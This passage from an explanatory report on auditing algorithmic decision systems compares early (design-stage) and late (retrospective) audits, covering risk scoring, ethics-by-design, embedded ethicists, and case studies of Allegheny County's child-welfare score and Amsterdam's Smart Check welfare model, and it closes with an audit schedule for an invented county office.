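The failure analysis that begins during mapping is a standard safety engineering tool called "failure modes and effects analysis". It works much like the ranking in the hip-fracture audit, but the team starts it before anyone uses the system. The framework's risk chart combines severity and likelihood into a rating of high, medium or low. Engineers often add a third score, for how hard the failure would be to detect, and multiply the three scores.

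Suppose the county office is planning a replacement for its fraud-scoring system. The team scores three possible harms from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. (The scores are invented.)

| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disabled applicants face more wrongful checks than others | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Honest applicants give up their claims during a check | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
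| A delayed payment costs an honest applicant their home | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

On these scores, the team would deal with unequal checks first and lost homes last. If someone from the local advice centre who has seen several evictions persuaded the team to raise the likelihood of a lost home from 2 to 3, the product would become 5 × 3 × 3 = 45, and lost homes would move from last place to first. Raising the difficulty of detection by one point instead would give 5 × 2 × 4 = 40, which would also put lost homes first.

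The ranking is so fragile because the scores show only which level is higher, not by how much. Raising a likelihood score from 2 to 3 increases the product by half, but if 2 means once a year and 3 means once a month, the harm has become twelve times as frequent. Multiplying can also rank a nuisance above a disaster. A confusing letter that goes to nearly everyone, and that staff seldom hear about, might score 2 × 5 × 4 = 40, above the original 30 for a lost home.

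The products are still useful for starting an argument about priorities. Before scoring, the team should write down what each number means, and members should score separately before comparing answers. At least one of them should know the affected people well. The team can then move each score up and down by a point to see whether the ranking changes. It should deal with any harm of the highest severity, whatever its product.

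Likelihood is the hardest score to justify for a system nobody has used. Raji and colleagues would estimate it from how often failures occur in adversarial tests. But testers choose inputs to cause failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often the system will fail in ordinary use. Complaints about similar systems are probably a better guide. The list of harms also leaves out any that nobody has imagined, so the framework adds open "what if" questions to the scoring.

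### Tasks for engineers, or an ethicist in the team

An auditor can check whether a team dealt with these harms, but someone on the project has to address them. In one approach, ethics by design, the team turns principles into development tasks. In another, embedded ethics, an ethicist or social scientist joins the team.

Two research projects funded by the European Union, SHERPA and SIENNA, developed a detailed version of ethics by design for AI. The European Commission recommends it to AI projects in its research programme but doesn't require it. The method derives 63 tasks from six values and spreads them over six phases, from setting objectives to testing. Transparency, for example, requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Designers plan a notice, programmers build it, and testers check whether users understood it. If they didn't, the team treats the problem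 like any other bug. A team whose objectives conflict with one of the values has to reconsider them before it designs anything.

The idea is that engineers are better at specified tasks than at open-ended moral philosophy. A fixed list may miss whatever is unusual about a project, so the method's developers recommend that an ethicist assess each project near the start. The workload is another concern. The developers reply that even half a percent of a project's time could amount to weeks or months, but that is true only of large projects. Half a percent of a project that takes five person-years is little more than a week, which isn't much for 63 tasks.

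Ethics by design is still supported mostly by argument. Its developers have not shown that systems built this way turn out better than others. Rattay and colleagues watched a city team use an ethics toolkit, and the team became less sure who was responsible for what. This suggests that each task needs a named person responsible for it as well as a description.

There are more examples of embedded ethics. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven health projects since 2019, when the Technical University of Munich first tried the approach. In one project, the researchers tested models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The performance gap between men and women was wider among older patients, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. In another, a researcher who observed work on brain implants realised that patients needed a plan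 for what would happen when a trial ended, including who would maintain the implant. A good task list would probably have led to the X-ray comparison, but the problem with the implants is easier to notice by watching researchers and patients together.

Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice*, give a fuller account of one of the seven. They spent more than four years with a project building GARMI, a humanoid robot to help care for older people. They joined two years after the project launched, too late to influence the earliest choices but while the engineers were still working on the first prototype. They saw that the engineers' meetings with care workers were mostly about getting the workers to accept the robot, so they brought together three roboticists and three nursing experts to discuss, using Lego models, what a care robot should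 be like.

Later the group discussed who would be responsible if the robot hurt someone. The engineers proposed a data recorder, and after focus groups with care workers and the public, the team decided that people without technical training should be able to understand its contents. The resulting design includes a visual replay that nurses and older users can follow, and it should also make any later audit easier. But members of the public in the focus groups kept drifting from the robot to superintelligence and machines that replace nurses altogether, which illustrates how hard it is to consult people about a system they haven't used.

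Both articles are by people judging their own work, and several of them worked on both. Neither compares a project that had an ethicist with a similar one that didn't. The approach is also expensive. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project, which many teams can't afford. Doctoral students on the robot project found that joint work took time from the specialised research they needed for their degrees. Breuer and colleagues also cite embedded researchers in other fields who were sidelined or avoided speaking openly about problems. The Munich group was partly protected from this because the robot project didn't fund it.

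A team that can afford both the task list and an ethicist should use the list for routine matters, such as consent and comparisons between groups, so that the ethicist has time for issues specific to the project. The team will still need a separate auditor.

### What an observer can record

The design history file contains what the team chose to write down. Wu doubts that such records and later interviews are enough, so he watched developers make their choices. From October to December 2023, he studied the Belgrade AI lab of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats. The lab was building a system that turns recordings of international conferences into written reports. Wu visited twice, joined online meetings, looked at code and interviewed staff.

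He found that the system's standard for a good report came from a handful of people. The foundation's director had been interested in such systems since his master's thesis in 1992, and wanted one that automated the whole workflow. A linguist taught the lab to treat a conversation as questions and answers. A debater taught it to divide an answer into key points and supporting facts. An experienced conference reporter cared mainly about what was new in speakers' remarks compared with previous years, and the lab began researching that too. Each preference affected which parts of a diplomat's speech would reach the reader.

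The lab's manager was also worried about its chatbot, which answered questions by retrieving passages from transcripts. It might find a passage in which Donald Trump called for a border wall but not whether he was president at the time, and so confuse a personal opinion with official American policy. The manager saw this as a performance problem, but Wu considers it an ethical one too, because users could come away with false beliefs about a country's position. An auditor who asked this team which ethical issues it had discussed might hear "none", so it would be better to ask what had gone wrong with the system and what had worried people.

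The study shows that small, informal choices can matter, but it doesn't show how many of them a later audit would miss, since nobody did one at the same lab. An auditor could have learned the director's views from a book he had published. At Duke, interviews recovered several options the sepsis team had rejected. The linguist's influence would be easier to miss, because the lab may never have thought of it as a decision.

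Wu proposes an ethnographic audit trail, in which an ethicist or social scientist would observe development. Software already logs changes to code, and Meta published a running log of the training of one of its language models. The observer would add a record of the discussions behind the changes. Wu hasn't tested the method and presents it as an addition to other audits. He expects it to be most useful where the stakes are high or the technology is new.

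Building an audit into development would be expensive. One full-time observer working 1,700 hours a year would spend 3,400 hours on a two-year project, compared with about 2,000 for AstraZeneca's entire audit. Companies may also refuse to let an outsider in. Wu got access partly because he could write some code, and he noticed that people with more programming skill won more trust and saw more of the system. Observers who can both program and study people at work are probably hard to find.

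Observers also affect the work they record. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation, and he drew flowcharts and wrote instructions for the part of the system that summarised discussions, so he was recording choices he had helped to make. He thinks an observer's influence could be beneficial because it could encourage developers to talk about ethics. That may well improve the system, but the record won't show how the team would have behaved alone. Some developers may also move awkward conversations to private messages, especially if their managers can read the notes.

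A cheaper version would send the observer only to meetings about ethically contested decisions. For other important choices, the team could write a few lines on the same day, recording the options, the reason for the choice and who disagreed. The company should also promise not to use any of these notes to assess staff.

### Why most checks still come late

Few outside schemes give a company much reason to do this early work. The trust marks examined in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, for instance, mostly apply once a model exists. The paper, published in July 2026, covers the 24 trust marks among the 938 tools for trustworthy AI in the OECD's catalogue a year earlier. The marks are aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and much less often at policymakers or the public sector. Training materials were the least common type of tool in the whole catalogue.

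The analysis relies on the OECD's own labels, and the number of stages a mark covers doesn't measure how strict the mark is. Still, a hospital that buys a system with a trust mark shouldn't assume that anyone questioned the system's purpose or training data. Certifiers may prefer finished systems partly because they can test them. They could check earlier stages too if developers had to supply a design history file.

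Pressure inside companies also helps explain why ethics reviews come late. The practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral thesis posted online in June 2026, often had to defend work on fairness against deadlines and budgets, and good intentions faded as projects sped up. Some wanted common outside standards, such as those in the EU's AI Act, because each company was deciding for itself what fairness required.

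One participant had a better experience, with ethics gates that worked in a team using short development cycles. A gate is a point that a project can't pass without approval. This suggests that speed alone doesn't rule out early checks. But the thesis draws on only nine interviews, with some participants recruited through referrals, so it can't show how common either experience is.

### How built-in audits fail

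A checklist works best the first few times, before people learn which answers get approved. Everyone can say yes to "Have you considered fairness?", so Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions and suggest asking designers to describe how they assess ethical risks. The county's checklist could ask, "Which group had the most wrongful flags in the last test, and what did you change as a result?" The auditor should compare a few answers with the files each time. If the answers for two unrelated projects match word for word, somebody probably copied them.

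Auditors can also grow too close to the team. Internal auditors already have a stake in the company's success, and Raji and colleagues warn that internal audits can turn into reputation management. After a year of meetings, an auditor may like the engineers and may have suggested half of the fixes. Keeping a distance would avoid this, but people tend to tell more to someone they trust, so a company can divide the job instead. One auditor stays with the team throughout, and a second, who hasn't worked with the team, reads the design history file and runs the final tests. Neither should report to the head of the product.

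Some gates are a formality because nobody has the authority to halt a project there. In the framework, auditors inform the decision to release a system but don't make it. If managers have promised delivery in March, a critical report in February may produce little more than a list of improvements for the next version. A company that has approved 40 projects at its gates without delaying or changing one should have to explain why. Owners do sometimes stop a project, as Amsterdam did when it abandoned its welfare-fraud model after a pilot, but relying on them to do so is risky.

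It helps to agree on the conditions for stopping before spending much money. The county could decide not to release its new system if the false alarm rate is more than five percentage points higher for disabled applicants than for others. It should also decide what to do if it has too few records to compare the rates. One named person should have the power to stop the release, and anyone who overrules that person should have to file a signed explanation.

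Even a careful approval can become outdated when the system changes. Suppose the auditors approve the county's system in May, and in July the supplier adds the time each applicant has lived at their current address. This seemingly harmless input could disadvantage people who have just left hospital or fled a violent partner, because they have often moved recently. It may also change how the model uses its other inputs. Raji and colleagues point out that improving one part of a machine learning system in isolation is practically impossible.

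An approval should therefore name the exact version it covers and list the changes that would cancel the approval, such as a new input, a new source of data or a different cut-off. After smaller updates, the team can rerun a fixed set of tests and send the auditor the results for each group. The approval should also expire after a set period, because the people who apply for housing benefit may change even if the software doesn't.

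## What early and late audits find, and how to choose between them

Few organisations can afford every check at every stage, so most have to decide how much to spend before a system's release and how much afterwards. Three projects give some idea of what organisations get for that money: a tool for assessing skin lesions, a child-welfare score in Pennsylvania and a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam.

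### A skin lesion tool still being designed

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence built a prototype called exAID, which explains the decisions of neural networks that classify pictures of skin lesions. If a network labels a mole as melanoma, exAID points to features from dermatologists' checklists, such as irregular dots. Zicari's group used Z-Inspection to examine the design early on, and described the work in *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* (2021). The engineers met 35 experts in three online workshops.

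The experts first asked whether anyone needed the tool. The engineers had started from a technical problem, doctors' reluctance to rely on a network that gave no reasons, and hadn't yet decided whether the users would be dermatologists or patients checking their own skin.

The doctors in the workshops then disagreed about what a good tool would do. The dermatologists wanted to catch melanomas early and considered the removal of a mole a small harm. The specialists in evidence-based medicine replied that some melanomas would never hurt the patient, and that nobody can reliably tell which ones before removing them. Finding a harmless melanoma is called overdiagnosis, because the diagnosis is correct but the patient gets surgery and a cancer label for no benefit. The specialists cited an Australian study that estimated that 54% of melanoma diagnoses in women and 58% in men were overdiagnoses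 in 2012. If so, a more sensitive tool could do better on an ordinary accuracy test and still leave patients worse off. The team's patient representative added that only the patient can judge whether a harm is small.

The engineers hadn't dealt with overdiagnosis in their prototype, and the dispute led them to redefine the tool's main aim. The article first describes a tool that explains a network's decisions and later one that helps clinicians decide whether a lesion needs further steps, though it doesn't compare the two aims directly. The later aim is closer to the decision a dermatologist has to make. Changing the aim at that point took only a few workshops.

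The engineers could also still choose which patients the tool would serve. The training images included no darker skin, so the prototype was unsuitable for people with darker skin. The article considers an argument that this might be fair because melanoma is 20 to 30 times less common among Black people than among White people. But Black patients who get melanoma are more likely to die of it, partly because doctors diagnose it later. The experts did not resolve whether the exclusion was fair. The engineers could still collect more images or restrict the tool to the patients it suits.

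In Copenhagen, by contrast, the assessors of the cardiac arrest system mostly recommended changes around an existing product, such as explaining its alerts. But they had the results of a randomised trial. Nobody had yet tried exAID in a clinic, so the skin lesion team's workshops couldn't show whether either version of the aim would help patients.

The evidence that the early work improved exAID comes from the people who did that work, and the article doesn't cover the tool's use in practice. Three of the team's own experts represented the patient's view, including a journalist who had visited dermatologists for research. The team planned to consult patient groups in the next phase, although patients might already have had views on the aim.

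### Allegheny County's child-welfare score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible child neglect to investigate. It estimates the chance that the county will place a child in foster care within two years and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse or severe neglect regardless of the score.

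The county launched the tool in 2016, after asking two ethicists to review the plan. Their paper, *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), discusses the tool as a proposal, but the published version is dated April 2017, after the launch. The county reports that their suggestions influenced staff training before the launch, so it must have received at least some of their advice by then. An auditor who wanted to know exactly what the ethicists foresaw before the launch would ask for their first draft.

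Dare and Gambrill anticipated many issues, including consent, the use of relatives' records, false alarms, missed cases, stigma, staff training and the need for services that help families. They also warned that the data might contain racial bias, since Black children were almost three times as likely as White children to have some contact with the child welfare system. They still judged the tool ethically appropriate, provided the county followed their recommendations. They compared it with the existing process, in which call screeners also made mistakes, and argued that refusing to use the most accurate method would raise its own ethical problems.

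Their answer to the racial disparity depended on what a high score leads to. When the police stop and search someone because of biased records, they expose that person to punishment. In Allegheny, a high score would lead to a home visit, where a professional could learn the child's real situation and offer help. This argument works only if investigations are mostly helpful, but many families may experience them as a threat.

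In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted the favourable verdict and described three hours of staff training, weekly reports and contracts for two outside evaluations. But it did not treat consent and privacy as "relevant concerns", because call screeners could already see all the data. Dare and Gambrill had made a similar argument but still wanted rules for using relatives' information.

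Allegheny County did carry out the monitoring. Its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists a 2018 evaluation of how staff used the tool and a 2019 study of the tool's effects by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University.

The most critical later audit, the American Civil Liberties Union's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), draws on the model's weights and on records with about 800 variables. The table compares the ethicists' review of the plan with that audit and the earlier research it summarises.

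| Issue | Review of the plan | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| One score for a whole household | Described without objection | The rules mark 33% of Black households and 20% of other households as high risk |
| Racial disparity | Foreseen as a risk in the data | Call screeners' decisions produced smaller disparities than strict obedience to the tool would have |
| Errors | Expected at any cut-off | A technical fault miscalculated some scores; even among children with the top score, the county removed fewer than half |
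| Choice of variables | Not discussed | The developers had called a threshold for choosing variables "rather arbitrary" |
| Old records | Discussed as a question of consent and access | Families can't change some of the facts that raise their scores |

The household score is the clearest omission. The ACLU imagines a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The call concerns the youngest, but the eldest child's 18 puts the whole family in the high-risk group. The county then investigates unless a supervisor overrides the rule. Dare and Gambrill knew that the tool would use the highest score in the household. Before the launch, they could have asked the developers to use past referrals to calculate how this would affect Black and other families.

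They also didn't question what the tool predicts, which is removal from home. The county decides whether to remove a child, so removal is an imperfect proxy for neglect, and a high score may make it more likely by prompting an investigation. An early reviewer could have noticed both problems from the plan alone.

Other findings required the tool to be in use, such as how call screeners would respond to a faulty score. Cheng and colleagues studied the screeners' decisions and found that the screeners reduced the disparity that the tool's recommendations alone would have caused. This supports the ethicists' advice to leave room for professional judgement.

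The ACLU asked the county for comments in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published. The county had addressed some of these points in its 2017 response, arguing that human decisions were subject to the same errors and disparities, and that the tool was more accurate and easier to inspect. Its policy before it had the tool was also to assess every child named in a call, though this doesn't explain why call screeners should see only the highest score. Some evidence supports the county. Research found that gaps between Black and White children in investigations and removals narrowed after the tool's introduction, though the county had contracted two of the researchers to build the tool. A tool can mark more Black families as high risk and still reduce a disparity if the staff using it had been treating those families even more unequally.

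### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers were already making this choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of the faulty applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from three news organisations, describes most of what happened.

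The city took many of the precautions that experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and left out gender, nationality and postcode. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients, asked the city to stop, arguing that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

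The first test, on past applications, went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates based on totals that the city supplied. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

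The city had chosen this measure, wrongful flags as a share of everyone in a group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Measuring wrongful flags as a share of the people flagged would have reversed the comparison, because the model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch citizens it flagged and 33.3% of the others. An auditor who cared most about whether flags were equally likely to be correct for each group would have worried about the Dutch applicants.

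To correct the bias, the city gave less weight in training to past faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to their sound ones. This nearly removed the gap on the old data. It also increased the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a pilot that ended in summer 2023. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mainly increased the number of investigations and hardly changed the chance that an investigation found a problem.

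The city's account is more favourable. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworkers' decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's.

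"Inconclusive" may be a fair word for the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women (numbers invented to match the 22%). The gap is about 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −0.8 to 5.3, so chance could explain it. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation. Pilot reports should therefore give the counts as well as the ratio.

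In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project manager had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Critics can reasonably conclude that the early safeguards failed. The bias tests had suggested the model was ready, but the pilot contradicted them. Representatives of the affected people had asked the city to stop more than a year before the pilot began. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it had used every recommended tool on a project that was wrong from the start. One council member wondered whether the city could have spent the money on staff to talk to residents in person.

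But the city did measure the model's errors, and it stopped the project before the model went into routine use. The student-grant agency DUO, by contrast, used its risk rules for more than a decade without evaluating them. On this reading, the city's pilot worked as a pilot should, because it caught problems that earlier tests had missed.

Both readings are partly true, because the safeguards served different purposes. The bias tests poorly predicted the model's behaviour in use. The pilot worked, and so did the city's insistence on evidence against discrimination, because an official had the power to act on it. The consultation changed the list of variables but couldn't change the decision to build.

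It should have been clear before the pilot that the model was likely to flag too many applicants unless someone adjusted the cut-off. More than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would easily have fixed this problem. The new pattern of bias is harder to explain, and probably harder to predict.

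Stopping the model also didn't end the unfairness. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens, according to the city's own analysis. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the journalists published.

A later auditor would need to read the public record with care. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check marks the model as out of use, but the September 2025 version still lists its expected advantages, including more equal treatment and better decisions than a member of staff would make. Someone who read only that entry might think the model had worked well and not understand why the city stopped using it.

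### How far the cases can be compared

These few cases involve very different systems. A fair test of audit timing would randomly assign many similar projects to an early audit, a late one or both. None of the studies described so far did this.

The Allegheny audits also differed in access as well as timing. The ethicists commented on two research papers, while the ACLU had the data and the model. If the ethicists had had the same access, they might have found the household disparity before launch. In Rotterdam, journalists exposed racial and gender biases in a welfare-fraud model after the city had put it into use. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes similarly argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that someone could have identified those biases beforehand by examining the model's categories and their history in the Dutch welfare system. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it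 had never run a test for disproportionate flagging, so the late discovery of the biases is little evidence of what an early audit would have missed.

Published cases are also a biased sample. When an early review prevents a fault, there is often nothing to publish. Late audits tend to begin where someone already suspects a problem. Comparing how many faults each kind of audit finds would therefore make late audits look more productive than they are.

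With those limits, the cases suggest that early and late audits suit different questions. An early audit is better for questioning the aim, the data, what the system predicts and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. Only a later audit can measure what staff do with the results and what happens to people. Many faults belong to neither group, and an early auditor can find them if given the data.

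### When an early review pays for itself

In this invented example, an early review costs €20,000, and a project has a 30% chance of having a serious fault. Correcting the fault costs €10,000 during design or €200,000 once the system is in use, so catching it early saves €190,000. A review that caught every fault would therefore save an average of 0.30 × €190,000 = €57,000 per project, before subtracting the cost of the review.

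No review catches everything. To recover its cost, this one has to catch a share of at least

20,000 / 57,000 ≈ 35%

of such faults. If late discovery also causes €100,000 of harm to the people affected, each early catch saves €290,000, and the average possible saving rises to €87,000. The review then has to catch only 20,000 / 87,000 ≈ 23%.

The difference between 35% and 23% matters because the owner often doesn't pay for the harm. A review that catches 30% of serious faults would lose the owner money but still be worthwhile for society as a whole. This gives regulators or buyers a reason to require early reviews, or to make owners compensate the people they harm.

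Whether the review is worth its cost depends heavily on the chance of a fault. If that chance were 10% instead of 30%, even a perfect review would save only €19,000 in corrections, less than its cost. Counting the harm avoided as well, the review would have to catch about 69% of faults to cover its cost. A small, low-risk project may therefore need a cheaper review or none at all.

The calculation also assumes that somebody eventually finds and corrects every fault. An owner who expects nobody to look for faults has little financial reason to pay for a review. Reviews can also raise false alarms. If this one prompted a needless €10,000 change in a fifth of the sound projects, it would cost another €1,400 per project on average, and the 35% would rise to about 38%.

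An early review can save more than it costs and still miss many serious faults. If it caught half of the serious faults, it would save the owner an average of €8,500 after deducting the cost of the review. But 15 of every 100 projects would still go into use with a serious fault that only a later check could find.

### Choosing the kind of audit

The choice between an early and a late audit depends on how far along the system is, what is at stake, what records exist and who has the power to change the design. If anyone is about to delete logs or close a supplier's account, the auditor should secure the records before considering the other factors.

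1. **List the decisions that are still open.** If the purpose and data are open, build the audit into development. If the system is half-built, examine the choices already made, then plan checks for the remaining ones. If it is in use, start with a retrospective audit. A retired system can still need one, for the sake of the people it harmed.
2. **Judge the stakes.** Consider how many people the system affects, whether they can avoid it, and whether anyone could reverse the harm. A system that can separate a family or stop someone's income needs both kinds of audit. For a tool that sorts office supplies, a short early review and an address for complaints will do.
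3. **Check the records.** With good records, a retrospective auditor can trace a fault to the decision behind it. With poor ones, it is better to spend the money on tests and interviews and have the owner start keeping proper records. A new project with no record-keeping plan isn't ready for a built-in audit.
4. **Find out who can change or stop the system.** If the auditor can influence only its wording, a long review of its design is poor value. For a bought system that the supplier refuses to alter, the auditor can test the outputs, recommend limits on use and prepare conditions for the next contract. If nobody is willing to stop a project, an audit before release may do little except make the release look responsible.

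These considerations can conflict. A hospital might have a high-stakes system, no records and a supplier that won't cooperate. It should then decide whether to audit based on the stakes, and how to audit based on the other considerations. If the auditor can't get enough evidence to judge a dangerous system, it may be sensible to recommend suspending it.

If the budget covers only one audit of a new high-stakes system, an early audit is usually better, provided the auditor can see the data and someone can stop the project. For a system already making decisions about people, a retrospective audit is better than waiting for the next redesign, because waiting would leave those people exposed to any harm the system causes.

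### A schedule that combines both

The invented county office, which is planning a replacement for its fraud-scoring system, could use the following schedule.

| When | Work | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before committing to the project | Ask applicants and advisers about it; measure the errors of the current process | Whether to build anything |
| Before training the model | Check the labels, the quantity to predict and who is missing from the data | Whether the data are good enough |
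| Before the pilot | Test on past cases with a realistic share of fraud; set the cut-off, the pilot's size and the conditions for stopping | Whether to try it on new applications |
| During the pilot | Have caseworkers screen the same applications without seeing the scores | Whether to release it |
| Six to twelve months after release | Retrospective audit by people who took no part in development | Whether to keep, correct or withdraw it |
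| After a major change | Repeat the checks that the change could affect | Whether the approval still holds |
| At retirement | Keep the findings and logs; look for people still owed redress | What the next system must do differently |

The pilot row is meant to avoid Amsterdam's difficulty. If caseworkers and the model assess the same applications, the office can compare their results directly. The scores shouldn't affect anybody's payment until that comparison is complete. The office should also investigate a random sample of the applications that neither the caseworkers nor the model flagged.

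Vetter and colleagues suggest making an ethical assessment part of the acceptance test, in which a buyer checks that a system meets its requirements before taking delivery. The county could require this in its contract and withhold the final payment until the system passes. They also recommend passing the assessment's records on to the developers of a replacement system, who would then know why 0.7 was a bad cut-off and which labels not to trust.

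The office should reserve the money for the retrospective audit when it approves the project. A year after release, the development budget will have been spent, and the managers who would have to ask for more may have approved the system themselves. If costs rise in the meantime, the office could combine the data review with the tests before the pilot. It should keep the first check, which costs little and can prevent the whole expense, and the audit after release, when it can first ask applicants how the system has affected them.
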